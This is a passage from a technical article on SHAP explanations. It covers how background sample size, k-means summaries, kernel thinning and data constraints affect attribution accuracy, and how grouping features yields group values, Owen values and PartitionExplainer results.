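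Comparing the background sample's average prediction with the full training set's takes only one model evaluation per training row and can reveal an unrepresentative sample. The attributions can still be inaccurate when the two averages match, because errors in different features can cancel out.

**Evaluating more coalitions does not remove the background error.** Even with all 2ᵈ coalitions, KernelSHAP returns the exact Shapley values for the sampled background rows, which still differ from the values for the full training set. Hwang and colleagues evaluated every coalition on credit data with ten features. For a neural network, pairs of runs gave different top-three features 49% of the time with 100 background rows and 19% of the time with 1,600.

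The word "exact" in software documentation can therefore mislead. In the kernelshap package, it means exact with respect to the chosen background. Exact runs returned standard errors of zero until version 0.8.0, when the package stopped returning standard errors for them, according to its changelog (ModelOriented, 2025).

**Small training sets are a favourable case.** Sampling without replacement never uses the same row twice, so the error disappears once the sample includes the whole dataset. For m rows from a training set of M, the standard error is approximately

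$$\frac{s_i}{\sqrt m}\sqrt{1-\frac{m}{M}}$$

With 100 rows out of 50,000, the second factor is 0.999, which makes no practical difference. With 300 rows out of 400, it is 0.5. In the example above, 300 rows from a very large dataset would put the two features in the wrong order 19% of the time, compared with 4% for 300 rows out of 400. The correction assumes that the full training set is the intended background. If the training set stands in for a wider population, the error from having only 400 rows remains.

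### Library defaults

The Python SHAP library uses a component called a masker to fill in absent features for tabular data. The standard masker, Independent, uses at most 100 background rows by default and subsamples larger datasets. Its documentation describes "about 1, 10, 100, or 1000" rows as reasonable choices, but the standard error is more than 30 times larger with 1 row than with 1000.

Someone who passes 50,000 background rows may not realise that the explanation uses only 100. SHAP 0.52.0, released in May 2026, added a log message when this happens (*Release notes*, 2026), but it is logged at the INFO level, which Python hides by default.

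For the library's KernelSHAP explainer, by contrast, the SHAP documentation suggests using the whole training set as the background for small problems and a single reference row or a k-means summary for larger ones. If the background has more than 100 rows, the explainer prints a warning about slow run times and suggests shrinking it. *Shapley Additive Explanations*, a page from the InterpretML explanation toolkit, shows this warning for a background of just 455 rows. The warning does not mention the accuracy lost by shrinking the background.

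For neural networks, the SHAP library implements DeepSHAP as DeepExplainer, whose documentation describes 100 background rows as good and 1,000 as very good. The variance of the estimates is inversely proportional to the number of rows. The documentation mistakenly says that the variance shrinks with the square root of that number, which is true of the standard error.

The suggested background size for the R package kernelshap is 50 to 500 rows. Since version 0.7.0, released in 2024, the package draws 200 rows from the data to be explained if the user doesn't supply a background. If those data have 50 to 199 rows, it uses all of them, and if they have fewer than 50, it requires a separate background. Before version 0.9.1, the seed argument did not control this draw, so two runs with the same seed could use different backgrounds. Fixing the seed now makes the result repeatable but does not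 remove the sampling error.

Drawing background rows from the data being explained can also change the quantity being estimated. If an analyst passes only rejected loan applications, the default background consists of other rejected applicants. In Merrick and Taly's loan model, one rejected applicant's credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio all had attributions of 0.00 against the full set of applications, but 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03 against accepted applications only. The 95% confidence intervals were no wider than ±0.0007, so sampling error cannot explain the difference.

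### Experiments on background size

*An Empirical Study of the Effect of Background Data Size* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2022) was an early test of the 100-row convention. It used 44,918 admissions from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records, of which 3,958 ended in the patient's death. Yuan and colleagues trained a neural network with two hidden layers on 70% of the admissions to predict death from measurements such as age, blood pressure and platelet count. They then used DeepExplainer to explain its predictions for the other 13,476.

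The study compared backgrounds of 100, 200, 300, 400, 500 and 1,000 rows, drawing 100 random samples of each size from the training data. It used DeepExplainer, which does not sample coalitions, so the differences between runs came from the background.

The attributions became much more stable as the background grew. For age, the variance between runs, summed over the explained admissions, fell from 153 with 100 rows to 22 with 500 and 11 with 1,000. Summed over all 21 variables as well, the variance fell by a factor of about 13 from 100 to 1,000 rows, compared with the factor of 10 expected from simple averaging. The reduction for individual variables ranged from a factor of 5 for heart rate to 23 for sodium.

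Yuan and colleagues also ranked the variables by their total absolute attribution over all the explained admissions. They divided each ranking into quarters and compared every pair of runs in two ways. The Jaccard index measures how much the sets of variables in each quarter overlap. With five variables in a quarter, replacing one reduces the index from 1 to 0.67. The other score, adapted from the BLEU score for machine translation, measures how often neighbouring variables appear in the same order. It is the fourth root of the fraction of matching pairs, so it is usually higher than that fraction.

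| Quarter of the ranking | Jaccard, 100 rows | Jaccard, 1,000 rows | BLEU, 100 rows | BLEU, 1,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.903 | 0.936 | 0.478 | 0.657 |
| Second | 0.787 | 0.855 | 0.269 | 0.476 |
| Third | 0.832 | 0.911 | 0.360 | 0.624 |
| Bottom | 0.950 | 0.993 | 0.619 | 0.818 |
| Average | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.432 | 0.644 |

Both measures improved with background size, but the exact order still varied considerably with 1,000 rows. Averaging over thousands of explained admissions did not stabilize the order, because all the explanations in a run share the same background sample, so their errors do not cancel as independent errors would.

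The top and bottom quarters of the ranking were more stable than the middle two, so Yuan and colleagues concluded that SHAP is more reliable for the most and least important variables than for those in between. Part of this pattern may come from dividing the ranking into quarters, because a variable can leave a middle quarter in two directions but the top or bottom quarter in only one.

They recommended using as large a background as computing resources allow, and timing a trial run with 100 rows to predict the running time. For tree models, background TreeSHAP can process even large backgrounds quickly. The study covered only one dataset and one neural network, and did not determine an optimal background size.

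Even smaller backgrounds, of 30 cases each, gave unstable feature rankings in *Lightweight structure-aware explanations for rule-based models*, a study of radiotherapy risk in breast cancer. Across repeated draws, the rankings from any two had an average correlation of 0.59, and their top-ten lists shared about six features (average Jaccard index 0.43).

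## Selecting representative background rows

A random sample of 100 rows over-represents some kinds of row and under-represents others by chance. A deliberately chosen background set can represent the training data better with the same number of model evaluations. An analyst can use cluster averages in place of the data, or search for a small set of real rows distributed like the full dataset.

### K-means summaries

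K-means clustering divides the training rows into k groups of similar rows and represents each group by its average row, or centroid. The Python SHAP library has a function for this, which interpret-community's *gpu_kmeans* module adapts for GPUs. According to the module's documentation, the function weights each centroid by the number of rows it represents and, by default, rounds each coordinate to the nearest value that occurs in the data.

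*EMS Coreset* (2026), a paper on compressing datasets, expresses an attribution computed against a weighted background as the weighted average of the attributions against each background point separately. The error comes from replacing many rows with their average, not from the weights.

Suppose a model has a single feature and computes f(x) = x². The background values are −1, 0 and 1, and the explained row has x = 2. With only one feature, the attribution is the prediction minus the baseline, which is the average prediction over the background rows. That average is 2/3, so the attribution is 4 − 0.67 = 3.33. Replacing the three rows with their centroid, 0, changes the baseline to f(0) = 0 and the attribution to 4.

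For this model, the average output over a cluster exceeds the output at the centroid by the variance within the cluster, which here is 2/3. Using two clusters, {−1, 0} and {1}, lowers the within-cluster variance to 1/6 and the attribution to 3.5. For a linear model, unrounded centroids weighted by cluster size give the exact answer, because their weighted average is the mean of the data.

One background row drawn at random would give either 3 or 4, so repeated runs would reveal the error, but the single centroid gives 4 on every run.

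Models with sharp thresholds, such as decision trees, have a similar problem. If a model outputs 1 for incomes above 50 and 0 otherwise, background incomes of 20, 30, 40 and 90 give a baseline of 0.25. Replacing them with their centroid, 45, gives a baseline of 0. An applicant with an income of 60 would then get an attribution of 1 instead of 0.75.

When clusters differ in size, their centroids should be weighted by the number of rows they represent. KernelSHAP uses these weights, but Hwang and colleagues note that the Python library's permutation method receives only the list of centroids and counts them equally. For example, if the model is f(x) = x and the background has 90 rows at 0 and ten at 10, the background mean is 1. The correct attribution for x = 2 is then 2 − 1 = 1, and two weighted centroids reproduce it. Without the weights, the baseline becomes 5 and the attribution becomes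 −3, which has the wrong sign. The limitation comes from the Python library's implementation, since permutation sampling can use weights and the R function *permshap* has an argument for them.

Rounding guarantees that each coordinate is a value its feature can take, but not that the whole row makes sense. For example, if three 0/1 columns record whether a person is employed, unemployed or retired, and a cluster contains equal numbers of each, the centroid is 1/3 in every column. Rounding changes all three values to 0, so the row describes a person with no employment status.

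Alibi, Seldon's explanation library, avoids this by using k-means only when the data has no categorical or grouped features, and sampling rows at random otherwise. Its KernelSHAP documentation also recommends trying several ways of choosing the background before deploying explanations.

### Kernel thinning

Kernel thinning keeps real rows and looks for a subset that gives nearly the same averages as the full dataset. The average of any one function is easy to match, but a SHAP calculation needs a different average for every coalition and every explained row. Kernel thinning therefore tries to match the averages of a whole class of smooth functions at once. The measure it uses is the *maximum mean discrepancy*, which for n original rows x and m selected rows z is

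$$\mathrm{MMD}=\sup_{\|h\|\le 1}\left|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}h(x_i)-\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}h(z_j)\right|$$

This is the largest difference between the two averages over all functions h in the class. The kernel, a formula for the similarity of two rows, determines which functions belong to the class and how to scale them. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel, $k(x,z)=\exp(-\|x-z\|^2/2\sigma^2)$, which is 1 for identical rows and falls towards 0 as they move apart.

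Computing the discrepancy doesn't require searching through all the functions, because its square equals the average similarity within the original data, plus the average similarity within the subset, minus twice the average similarity between the two. The table applies this formula to the three background values above, with σ² = 2, and gives the attributions for x = 2.

| Background rows kept | MMD | Attribution, f = x² | Attribution, f = x |
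|---|---|---|---|
| −1, 0, 1 | 0 | 3.33 | 2 |
| −1, 1 | 0.12 | 3 | 2 |
| 0 | 0.24 | 4 | 2 |
| 0, 1 | 0.29 | 3.5 | 1.5 |

The rows −1 and 1 have the lowest discrepancy of the three subsets, but for f = x² the rows 0 and 1 give a closer answer. A low discrepancy limits the worst error over many functions but does not guarantee the smallest error for a particular one. Calculating the discrepancy does not require the model, so an analyst can thin the data once and reuse the subset for every model and every row being explained.

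*Kernel Thinning* (Dwivedi and Mackey, 2021) introduced the algorithm, which splits the data in half by taking rows in pairs and putting one row from each pair in each half, with random choices that favour keeping the halves similar. The algorithm repeats the split until the pieces are small enough, then picks the best piece and swaps individual rows to lower the discrepancy further.

Dwivedi and Mackey proved in *Kernel Thinning* (2021) that about √n rows can represent n rows with a worst-case error of roughly 1/√n over a class of functions, apart from logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the number of features. Ignoring those factors, thinning 10,000 rows to 100 gives an error of about 0.01, compared with 0.1 for 100 random rows. Their *Generalized Kernel Thinning* (2021) gave tighter guarantees for any single function in the class, and these do not depend on the number of features.

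The original algorithm's running time grows with the square of the number of rows, n. A later version, Compress++, takes time proportional to n log³ n, which makes it practical for large datasets.

### Compress then explain

*Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression* (Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2024) applied kernel thinning to SHAP backgrounds. Its method, "compress then explain", selects rows from the data with Compress++ and passes them to an ordinary explainer. This takes about three extra lines of code.

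They connected the discrepancy to explanations with a bound on the value of each coalition. If v uses the full background, ṽ uses the thinned one, and the model's output never exceeds C in absolute size, then

$$|v(S)-\tilde v(S)|\le C\cdot \mathrm{MMD}$$

An attribution is a weighted average of differences between two coalition values, so its error is at most twice this amount. For a model that outputs probabilities, C is 1, so a discrepancy of 0.05 allows an attribution error of up to 0.1.

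The bound gives reason to expect thinning to help, but it is of little use as an error bar. Baniecki and colleagues derive it for smoothed versions of the two datasets, not for the rows themselves. One step of the proof also requires the absent features to span a region of volume at most 1, which holds when every feature is scaled to between 0 and 1.

In experiments on five datasets with pretrained neural networks, Baniecki and colleagues thinned each background to about the square root of its size and repeated the selection 33 times. They compared the resulting attributions with those from the full validation set or, for large datasets, from a subset 20 times the size of the thinned background.

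Thinned backgrounds gave a mean absolute error 20% to 45% lower than random rows did, both for SHAP and for SAGE, a related measure of a feature's importance across a whole dataset. On four of the datasets, KernelSHAP's error fell by 38% to 40%. The error also varied about half as much from one selection of rows to the next.

In further tests on 48 datasets and several explanation methods, random sampling often needed two to three times as many rows, and therefore model evaluations, to match thinning. The two results agree, because reducing random error by 40% takes about 2.8 (1/0.6²) times as many rows.

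This gain is much smaller than the tenfold reduction in the 10,000-row example. The theory leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. It also assumes that the function is smooth in the sense the kernel requires, and a model's output may not be.

Thinning 1,000 rows to 32 took less than 0.1 seconds on a personal computer, and thinning 20,000 to 128 took less than a second. Running KernelSHAP on 9,000 rows with 128 background rows took 30 minutes, about a sixtieth as long as with the full background.

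Baniecki and colleagues also tried k-medoids, which selects a real row from the centre of each cluster, and it often produced higher errors than thinning. The SHAP library's k-means summary uses weighted averages instead of real rows, so this comparison does not show how well that summary performs.

Categorical features are difficult to handle because the Gaussian kernel depends on distances between rows. If a dataset codes three occupations as 1, 2 and 3, the kernel treats the first and third as less alike than the first and second, although the numbers are arbitrary. In the tests on 48 datasets, Baniecki and colleagues replaced each category with the average outcome for its members, and this worked well. As alternatives, they suggest leaving categorical columns out of the thinning step, or recoding them for that step only so that the model and the explainer can keep the original coding.

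Because thinning depends on distance, the scale of numerical features also matters. Differences in income measured in dollars would outweigh differences in age measured in years, so the columns need comparable scales before thinning. Baniecki and colleagues used scaled or standardized features throughout.

### Four backgrounds compared

In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang and colleagues compared thinning with random sampling, k-means, and stratification by prediction as ways of choosing 100 background rows. To stratify, they sorted the training rows by predicted probability, divided them into five equal bins and drew 20 random rows from each. This should keep the baseline, and so the sum of the attributions, close to its full-data value, but it does not control how that sum is divided among the features.

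Hwang and colleagues used four classification datasets, each with a different sort of outcome to predict: Diabetes (onset of the disease), German Credit and Give Me Some Credit (both credit risk), and ACS Income (whether a person earns more than $50,000). On each dataset, they trained a decision tree, a random forest, a boosted-tree model (XGBoost) and two neural networks, one of them FT-Transformer, a transformer for tabular data.

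They kept each trained model fixed and explained every test row five times, with a different background seed each time. The five runs give ten pairs per row. The percentages below are for KernelSHAP and FT-Transformer, and are shares of all such pairs across the explained rows.

| Dataset | Features | Training rows | Explained rows | Different top three, random | Different leading feature, random | Different leading feature, thinned |
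|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 8 | 313 | 79 | 30% | 5.9% | 7.3% |
| German Credit | 16 | 790 | 198 | 28% | 4.4% | 4.9% |
| ACS Income | 8 | 36,768 | 9,192 | 24% | – | – |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | 36,000 | 9,000 | 49% | 42.9% | 32.0% |

On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the most important feature differed between two runs with random backgrounds in 43% of cases. For 68% of applicants, it was not the same in all five runs, and thinning reduced this share only to 62%.

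On the two smallest datasets, thinning was slightly worse than random sampling. A random background of 100 rows covers almost a third of the Diabetes training set, so there is less room for improvement.

Hwang and colleagues simulated random disagreement to set a benchmark for each measure. With 100 background rows, almost no pair of explanations exceeded the benchmark for L2 distance, but on Give Me Some Credit the top three features changed in 10% to 65% of pairs, depending on the model and on whether the background was random, stratified or thinned. Many attributions on this dataset are small and close together, so slight changes can reorder them.

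A confident prediction did not guarantee a stable explanation. FT-Transformer gave one German Credit applicant a 94% probability of being a bad risk. Across five runs with random backgrounds, the attribution for credit amount ranged from 0.018 to 0.088, and its rank ranged from first to sixth. No feature was in the top three in more than three of the five runs.

Larger backgrounds made the top three features more stable, though not with every increase in size. Hwang and colleagues varied the background from 25 to 1,600 rows, or up to the full training set for the two smaller datasets. On Give Me Some Credit, the top three were still not fully stable with 1,600 random rows, but on Diabetes they almost stopped changing when the background included all 313 training rows.

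On German Credit, the top three still changed in 9% to 13% of pairs for the neural networks even with all 790 training rows as background. KernelSHAP evaluated only a sample of the coalitions for this dataset, and the setting meant to fix the coalition seed had no effect, so the German Credit results combine error from coalition sampling and background sampling. On the other three datasets, KernelSHAP evaluated every coalition, which avoids coalition sampling error. The study found similar patterns with the permutation method but could not confirm that it had controlled that method's internal randomness.

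The two sources also combine in an extra test on a heart-arrhythmia dataset with 278 features, where 1,024 coalitions are a tiny fraction of those possible. For the two neural networks, the leading feature differed in 34% to 38% of pairs and the top three in 78% to 84%, with little difference between random and thinned backgrounds. KernelSHAP also gave only ten features nonzero attributions in each explanation. According to the SHAP documentation, this has been the library's default since version 0.47.0, so a user with more than ten features has to change a setting to see attributions for all of them.

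### K-means and the full-background reference

Hwang and colleagues found that k-means gave much more consistent explanations than the other backgrounds on Diabetes and Give Me Some Credit, but these explanations often differed consistently from the full-background reference. On Give Me Some Credit, the average L2 distance from the reference was 0.026 to 0.051 with k-means, depending on the model, and 0.006 to 0.010 with random rows. Between 78% and 90% of the k-means explanations had a different top three from the reference.

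Some of the neural-network comparisons are unreliable. An explanation's baseline and attributions should add up to the model's prediction whatever the background, but for FT-Transformer these sums differed by as much as 0.216 between the sampled and reference runs. Something other than the background must have changed between the runs. For the tree models, the sums matched apart from rounding.

The decision tree therefore gives a cleaner comparison. Its top three features differed from the reference in 89% of explanations with k-means, 16% with thinning and 6% with random rows.

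Thinning did surprisingly poorly here, given that Baniecki and colleagues found gains for a neural network on a larger version of the same credit data. Part of the explanation may be that thinning matches the averages of smooth functions, while a decision tree's output jumps at each threshold. But Baniecki and colleagues also found improvements for XGBoost models, whose outputs jump too. An analyst with a tree model has reason to test thinning before relying on it.

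The k-means gap is an error if the user wants to compare an applicant with the whole training population and chose k-means only to save time. Unlike the standard error of a random background, it will not average out over repeated runs, but it should shrink as the number of clusters approaches the number of distinct rows.

Hwang and colleagues raise another reading, in which the compressed background has its own target quantity and the gap measures the difference between the two targets. This is mathematically correct, but useful only if someone wants to know the new quantity. A bank could easily explain to an applicant a comparison with 100 real customers it had chosen as typical, but a comparison with 100 rounded averages, some describing people who could not exist, is much harder to justify. For most users, the gap is therefore an error. Any chosen background can skew an explanation, so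 analysts should document their choice.

### Enforcing data constraints

KernelSHAP produces unrealistic hybrid rows when it combines background rows with the explained row, even if every background row is real. *RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) proposes a method for removing combinations that break known rules of the data.

One example is a 35-year-old loan applicant in a table that records both age and life stage. Age determines life stage, and 35 counts as "middle". KernelSHAP can keep the age of 35 and take the other values from a 63-year-old, which creates a 35-year-old whose life stage is "older". With every coalition and background row included, KernelSHAP gave life stage the largest attribution, 0.23, while RelShap gave it 0 and ranked age first.

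RelShap applies the rules to each hybrid row. Whenever a coalition includes age, RelShap fills in the matching life stage and takes only the undetermined features from the background. Removing unsuitable background rows in advance would not have the same effect, because the 63-year-old's record is valid on its own. RelShap finds such rules in the database design, the query that built the table and the data, and users can review them before applying them.

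An optional mode also traces each row back to the original database. If only one applicant is 35, keeping age identifies that person, and RelShap fills in employment and total transactions from the same record, so age alone reproduces the full prediction. This seems questionable as an explanation, since age gets credit for the other features only because nobody else in the table is 35.

Lee and colleagues tested RelShap on an artificial model that uses only age when age and life stage agree, but also responds to life stage when they conflict. KernelSHAP combined conflicting values in 31.8% of coalitions, and it ranked life stage first more often as the model's response to those conflicts grew stronger. Two methods that estimate realistic feature combinations from the data still produced conflicts in about 5% of coalitions. RelShap produced none and always ranked age above life stage.

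The test assumes that the model's behaviour on impossible rows should not count. Someone auditing the model's code might want to know that it responds to life stage at all, and the marginal value function would reveal this. RelShap therefore estimates a different quantity from KernelSHAP, so the distance between their results doesn't measure either method's error. On nine datasets, using only rules in which one feature determines another, the top-three feature lists from RelShap and the standard methods had an average Jaccard distance of 0.45.

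**RelShap can also reduce the number of model evaluations.** If feature a determines feature b, the coalitions {a} and {a, b} produce the same hybrid rows and can share one evaluation. With a third feature c, {a, c} and {a, b, c} can also share one, so the eight coalitions need only six evaluations. Lee and colleagues prove that this sharing leaves RelShap's own Shapley values unchanged. Sharing consistently reduced running time for the coalition-sampling methods Monte Carlo and Leverage SHAP, but the savings for KernelSHAP were more variable.

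Finding the rules took less than 12 seconds on seven of the nine datasets and about eight minutes on the slowest. The running-time comparisons exclude this step, which is needed only once per dataset. Small datasets can produce false rules, because a column whose values are all different appears to determine all the others. If the user doesn't remove such a rule, RelShap enforces it in every explanation.

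## Grouping features

Sampling evaluates only some of the 2ᵈ coalitions, whereas grouping features reduces their number. If a credit model has 12 columns about payment history, an analyst can treat them as a single feature, so that all 12 are either present or absent together.

### The group value

Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, put groups in place of features in the Shapley formula. With the features divided into G groups, the *group value* of group A is

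$$\phi_A=\sum_{T\subseteq \mathcal{G}\setminus\{A\}}\frac{|T|!\,(G-|T|-1)!}{G!}\,\bigl[v(T\cup A)-v(T)\bigr]$$

where 𝒢 is the set of all groups, T is a set of groups that excludes A, and |T| counts groups rather than features. v(T) is the value of the coalition containing every feature in those groups. Jullum and colleagues use the conditional value function, but the formula works equally well with the marginal one.

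Grouping d features into G groups reduces the number of coalitions from 2ᵈ to 2ᴳ. With 30 features in 5 groups, about 1.07 billion coalitions become 32. Evaluating all 32 with 100 background rows takes 3,200 model evaluations for each explained row, without coalition sampling. If dozens of groups remain, KernelSHAP can sample coalitions of groups just as it samples coalitions of features.

Many analysts instead compute an attribution for every feature and then add them up within each group. This makes a chart easier to read but saves no computation, and the sums can differ from the attributions computed by treating each group as a single feature.

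For the model f = abc, with a background of zeros and an explained row of ones, the output is 1 only if all three features are present. If a and b form one group and c is left by itself, either group alone produces 0 and the two together produce 1, so each group has a value of 1/2. Without grouping, each feature has a Shapley value of 1/3, so the sum for a and b is 2/3.

Both figures are exact, but the first comes from dividing the output between two groups, and the second from dividing it among three features. Grouping therefore changes the quantity being estimated, and a group's value also depends on how the analyst grouped the other features. Jullum and colleagues see no reason to prefer the sums, which take longer to compute and are not Shapley values of a game between groups. But someone who has already published feature-level attributions and wants a subtotal consistent with them needs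 the sum.

### When sums and group values agree

The difference between the two methods comes only from interactions of three or more features. To prove this, split the value function into pure interaction terms, one for each non-empty set of features T:

$$v(S)-v(\emptyset)=\sum_{\emptyset\ne T\subseteq S}c_T$$

The term c_T is added to the total only when every feature in T is present. For a single feature, it is the main effect, c_a = v({a}) − v(∅). For a pair, it is what remains after subtracting the baseline and both main effects, c_ab = v({a, b}) − v(∅) − c_a − c_b. Terms for larger sets follow the same pattern. Every value function has exactly one such decomposition, and *Fairness Analysis with Shapley-Owen Effects* (2024) uses it to obtain Shapley values.

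The Shapley values of a sum of games are the sums of the individual games' Shapley values, so we can consider one term at a time. The members of T have identical roles in its term, so each gets c_T/|T| and all other features get zero. If n of T's members belong to group A, adding up their attributions gives A a fraction n/|T| of the term.

When the groups are the players, all of T is present exactly when every group containing a member of T is present. If there are g such groups, they also play identical roles, so each gets 1/g of the term. The two methods therefore agree on a term whenever these groups each contain the same number of its members.

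| Features in the interaction | Split by group values | Split by sums |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 1 |
| Two, same group | 1 | 1 |
| Two, different groups | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Three, same group | 1 | 1 |
| Three, all in different groups | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Three, two of them in one group | 1/2, 1/2 | 2/3, 1/3 |

Main effects and pairwise interactions never make a group's Shapley value differ from the sum of its features' individual Shapley values. Interactions among three or more features can, although a four-way interaction with two features in each of two groups does not. The differences caused by several interactions may also cancel.

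A group's Shapley value can differ from the sum of its members' Shapley values, as in a three-player game from *Fairness Analysis with Shapley-Owen Effects*. The game's terms are 2 for b, 3 for {a, b}, 6 for {a, c}, 5 for {b, c} and −6 for {a, b, c}. The Shapley values are 2.5 for a, 4 for b and 3.5 for c, so a and b sum to 6.5. As a group, a and b add 5 when they come first and 10 when they join c, and the average of the two is a group value of 7.5. The gap of 1 arises only from the three-way term, because the group value includes half of −6 and the sum includes two-thirds of it.

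With the marginal value function, features have an interaction term only if they interact in the model. For boosted trees with at most two splits on any path, the sum of the individual features' Shapley values therefore equals the group's value. A logistic regression has no interactions in its log-odds, so the two also agree on that scale, but they can differ for its predicted probabilities.

The conditional value function is less convenient because dependence between features can create interactions that the model doesn't have. Jullum and colleagues prove that the two methods agree if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group, and the groups are statistically independent. In their simulations with ten normally distributed features in three or five groups, the gap between the methods was close to zero for linear models with uncorrelated features, even after they added products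 of features from different groups. The gap grew when the features were strongly correlated.

One of their non-linear models had a large gap even with uncorrelated features. The gap can't be real, since that model contains only pairwise interactions. It may be noise, because they computed the values from Monte Carlo averages of 1,000 draws.

### Owen values

A group value doesn't show how much each member contributed. The Owen value, introduced by Guillermo Owen in 1977, divides the group's share among its members. *What Moved the Alarm Score?* (2026) defines it as a feature's average gain over the feature orderings that keep each group's members adjacent.

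For f = abc with a and b grouped, the four such orders are abc, bac, cab and cba. The last feature added completes the product and gets the full credit of 1. That feature is c in two orders, b in one and a in one, so the Owen values are 1/4 for a, 1/4 for b and 1/2 for c. Ordinary Shapley values also include the order acb, which is not allowed here because c separates a from b.

The members' Owen values always add up to the group value, which is 1/2 here. *Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values* (2026) derives this from an equivalent two-step definition, which first divides the total among the groups and then divides each group's share among its members.

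Owen values need more coalitions than group values but far fewer than individual Shapley values. When the calculation splits one group into its features, it keeps every other group either wholly present or wholly absent. *Stability theory of game-theoretic group feature explanations for machine learning models* (Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues, 2021) shows that the work for one group grows as 2 raised to the sum of the number of groups and the number of features in that group. For 30 features in five groups of six, computing Owen values for all the features takes 4,992 distinct coalitions.

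### PartitionExplainer

The Python SHAP library's PartitionExplainer applies the same idea to groups within groups. It takes a binary tree that divides the features into two branches, each branch into two more, and so on down to single features. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, write the calculation for feature i as a recursion:

$$\Omega_i(Q,T)=\tfrac12\,\Omega_i(Q,\,T_1)+\tfrac12\,\Omega_i(Q\cup T_2,\,T_1)$$

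Here T is the current branch, T₁ is the part of it that contains i, T₂ is the other part, and Q is the set of features already present. At each level, the calculation averages the results with T₂ wholly absent and wholly present. When only feature i is left in the branch, Ω is the gain from adding i to Q.

The result depends on the tree. These are the possibilities for f = abc.

| Tree | a | b | c |
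|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b} and c | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| {a, c} and b | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| {b, c} and a | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| No tree (Shapley values) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The model treats the three features identically, but the one that the tree places by itself gets twice as much attribution as each of the others. Rerunning the explanation with the same tree would not reveal this discrepancy.

Again, only interactions of three or more features can have this effect. If the tree allows an order, it also allows the reverse, so each feature in a pair comes first in exactly half of the allowed orders, and any pairwise interaction is split equally. The toy model f = 2a + bc therefore gets attributions of 2, 0.5 and 0.5 for a, b and c with every tree. SHAP's documentation mentions this agreement only for linear models.

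It may also explain why the choice often matters little in practice. SHAP's *Exact explainer* tutorial explains an income model with and without a tree. The two explanations of a sample prediction are very similar, and the tutorial describes the differences for tabular data as generally small.

PartitionExplainer's group totals can also differ from the group values of Jullum and colleagues. If a, b and c in the table stand for three whole groups, each has a group value of 1/3, but a binary tree has to pair two of them first, which can change their totals.

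The amount of computation depends on the shape of the tree. With a balanced tree, the number of coalitions grows with the square of the number of features, so 32 features need on the order of 1,000 coalitions instead of 4.3 billion. But each extra level above a feature doubles the number of cases in which the calculation has to evaluate it. If the tree splits off one feature at a time, the last of 30 features is 29 levels down and has 2²⁹ cases, about 537 million. Clustering real data can produce lopsided trees, so it helps to check the tree before starting a long run.

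The time savings are modest when there are few features. SHAP's *Simple California Demo 2.0* explains 99 predictions of a house-price model with eight features. Exact Shapley values took 10.1 seconds, and PartitionExplainer took 2.1 seconds with a tree computed in advance or 4.9 seconds without one. TreeSHAP took 0.35 seconds.

The same demonstration introduces CoalitionExplainer, which accepts any user-defined nested grouping, such as location, building and residents, and does not require binary splits. The computation required at each level grows exponentially with the number of branches there. With all eight features on one level, it reproduced the Shapley values but took 24.8 seconds, more than twice as long as the exact method.

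**A limited budget adds another error.** If PartitionExplainer runs out of evaluations, it stops dividing the tree and splits each remaining group's value equally among its members. In the toy model f = 2a + bc, the group {a, b} has a value of 2.5, so if it isn't divided further, a and b get 1.25 each instead of 2 and 0.5.

Splitting a group's attribution equally among its features is reasonable for neighbouring pixels or words, but SHAP's tutorial *Partition explainer* warns that it can be undesirable for tabular data. The library's exact and permutation explainers can follow the same tree and divide every group.

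For images, a better tree can improve explanations when the number of model evaluations is small. PartitionExplainer cuts an image into rectangles, which rarely follow the outline of an object. Rashid and colleagues instead built trees by merging adjacent regions of similar colour, and on seven image tasks their method generally outperformed the rectangular version with the same number of evaluations. When twenty people ranked explanations from four methods by helpfulness, they put the colour-based version first in 51% of cases and the rectangular one first in 6%. These tests measure how well an explanation picks out the object and how useful people find it, so they don't establish which tree comes closer to the Shapley values.

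### Choosing the groups

Jullum and colleagues grouped features by meaning to explain a random forest that predicts car insurance claims. They sorted its 23 features into personal information, track record and car information, which reduced the number of coalitions from 8.4 million to eight. For a 37-year-old father with a revoked licence and ten points on his driving record, the track record group significantly raised the predicted risk. For a 60-year-old doctor with a red sports car and three recent claims, personal information lowered the predicted risk, while track record and car information raised it.

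Grouping hides the contributions of individual features. For one customer, a single mother of four who drove 27 miles to work, the personal information group raised predicted risk the most. Jullum and colleagues found this unsurprising given her commute and the two children who drive, but the group has 13 features, and its value cannot show which of them were responsible. Opposite effects within a group also cancel, so the group may appear irrelevant if one feature adds 0.2 and another subtracts 0.2.

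Losing this detail can be a serious problem when someone is entitled to an explanation. Miroshnikov and colleagues, who worked at a US lender, note that American law requires lenders to explain which attributes contributed to a rejection. A group label such as "personal information" would not tell an applicant much. An analyst can recover the detail by computing Owen values for only the relevant group, which takes 1,024 coalitions for a group of six in the 30-feature example.

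**Grouping by dependence** combines strongly correlated features. Shapley values tend to split credit among such features, so each may rank low even if together they matter a great deal. A group receives that credit as a single value. Grouping also makes hybrid rows more realistic. If b and c form a group in the first section's two-row example, their values always come from the same row, so the unrealistic combination b = 1, c = 0 never occurs.

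Miroshnikov and colleagues cluster features with the maximal information coefficient, a measure of dependence that also detects non-linear relationships. They prove that if the resulting groups are independent of one another, the marginal and conditional group values are equal, as they are for individual features that are independent. If the groups are weakly dependent, the two values are approximately equal.

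The SHAP library can also cluster features by how much their information about the outcome overlaps. In the income data from the *Exact explainer* tutorial, only marital status and family relationship shared more than half of their explanatory power.

**By interaction.** *Shapley Sets* (2023) takes the groups from the model instead of the data, by finding which features interact. If no interaction crosses from one group to another, each group's value is v(A) − v(∅), as the decomposition above implies, so one coalition per group is enough. The method must first find the interactions, which takes time roughly proportional to d log d. If all the features interact, it would produce a single group and no useful explanation.

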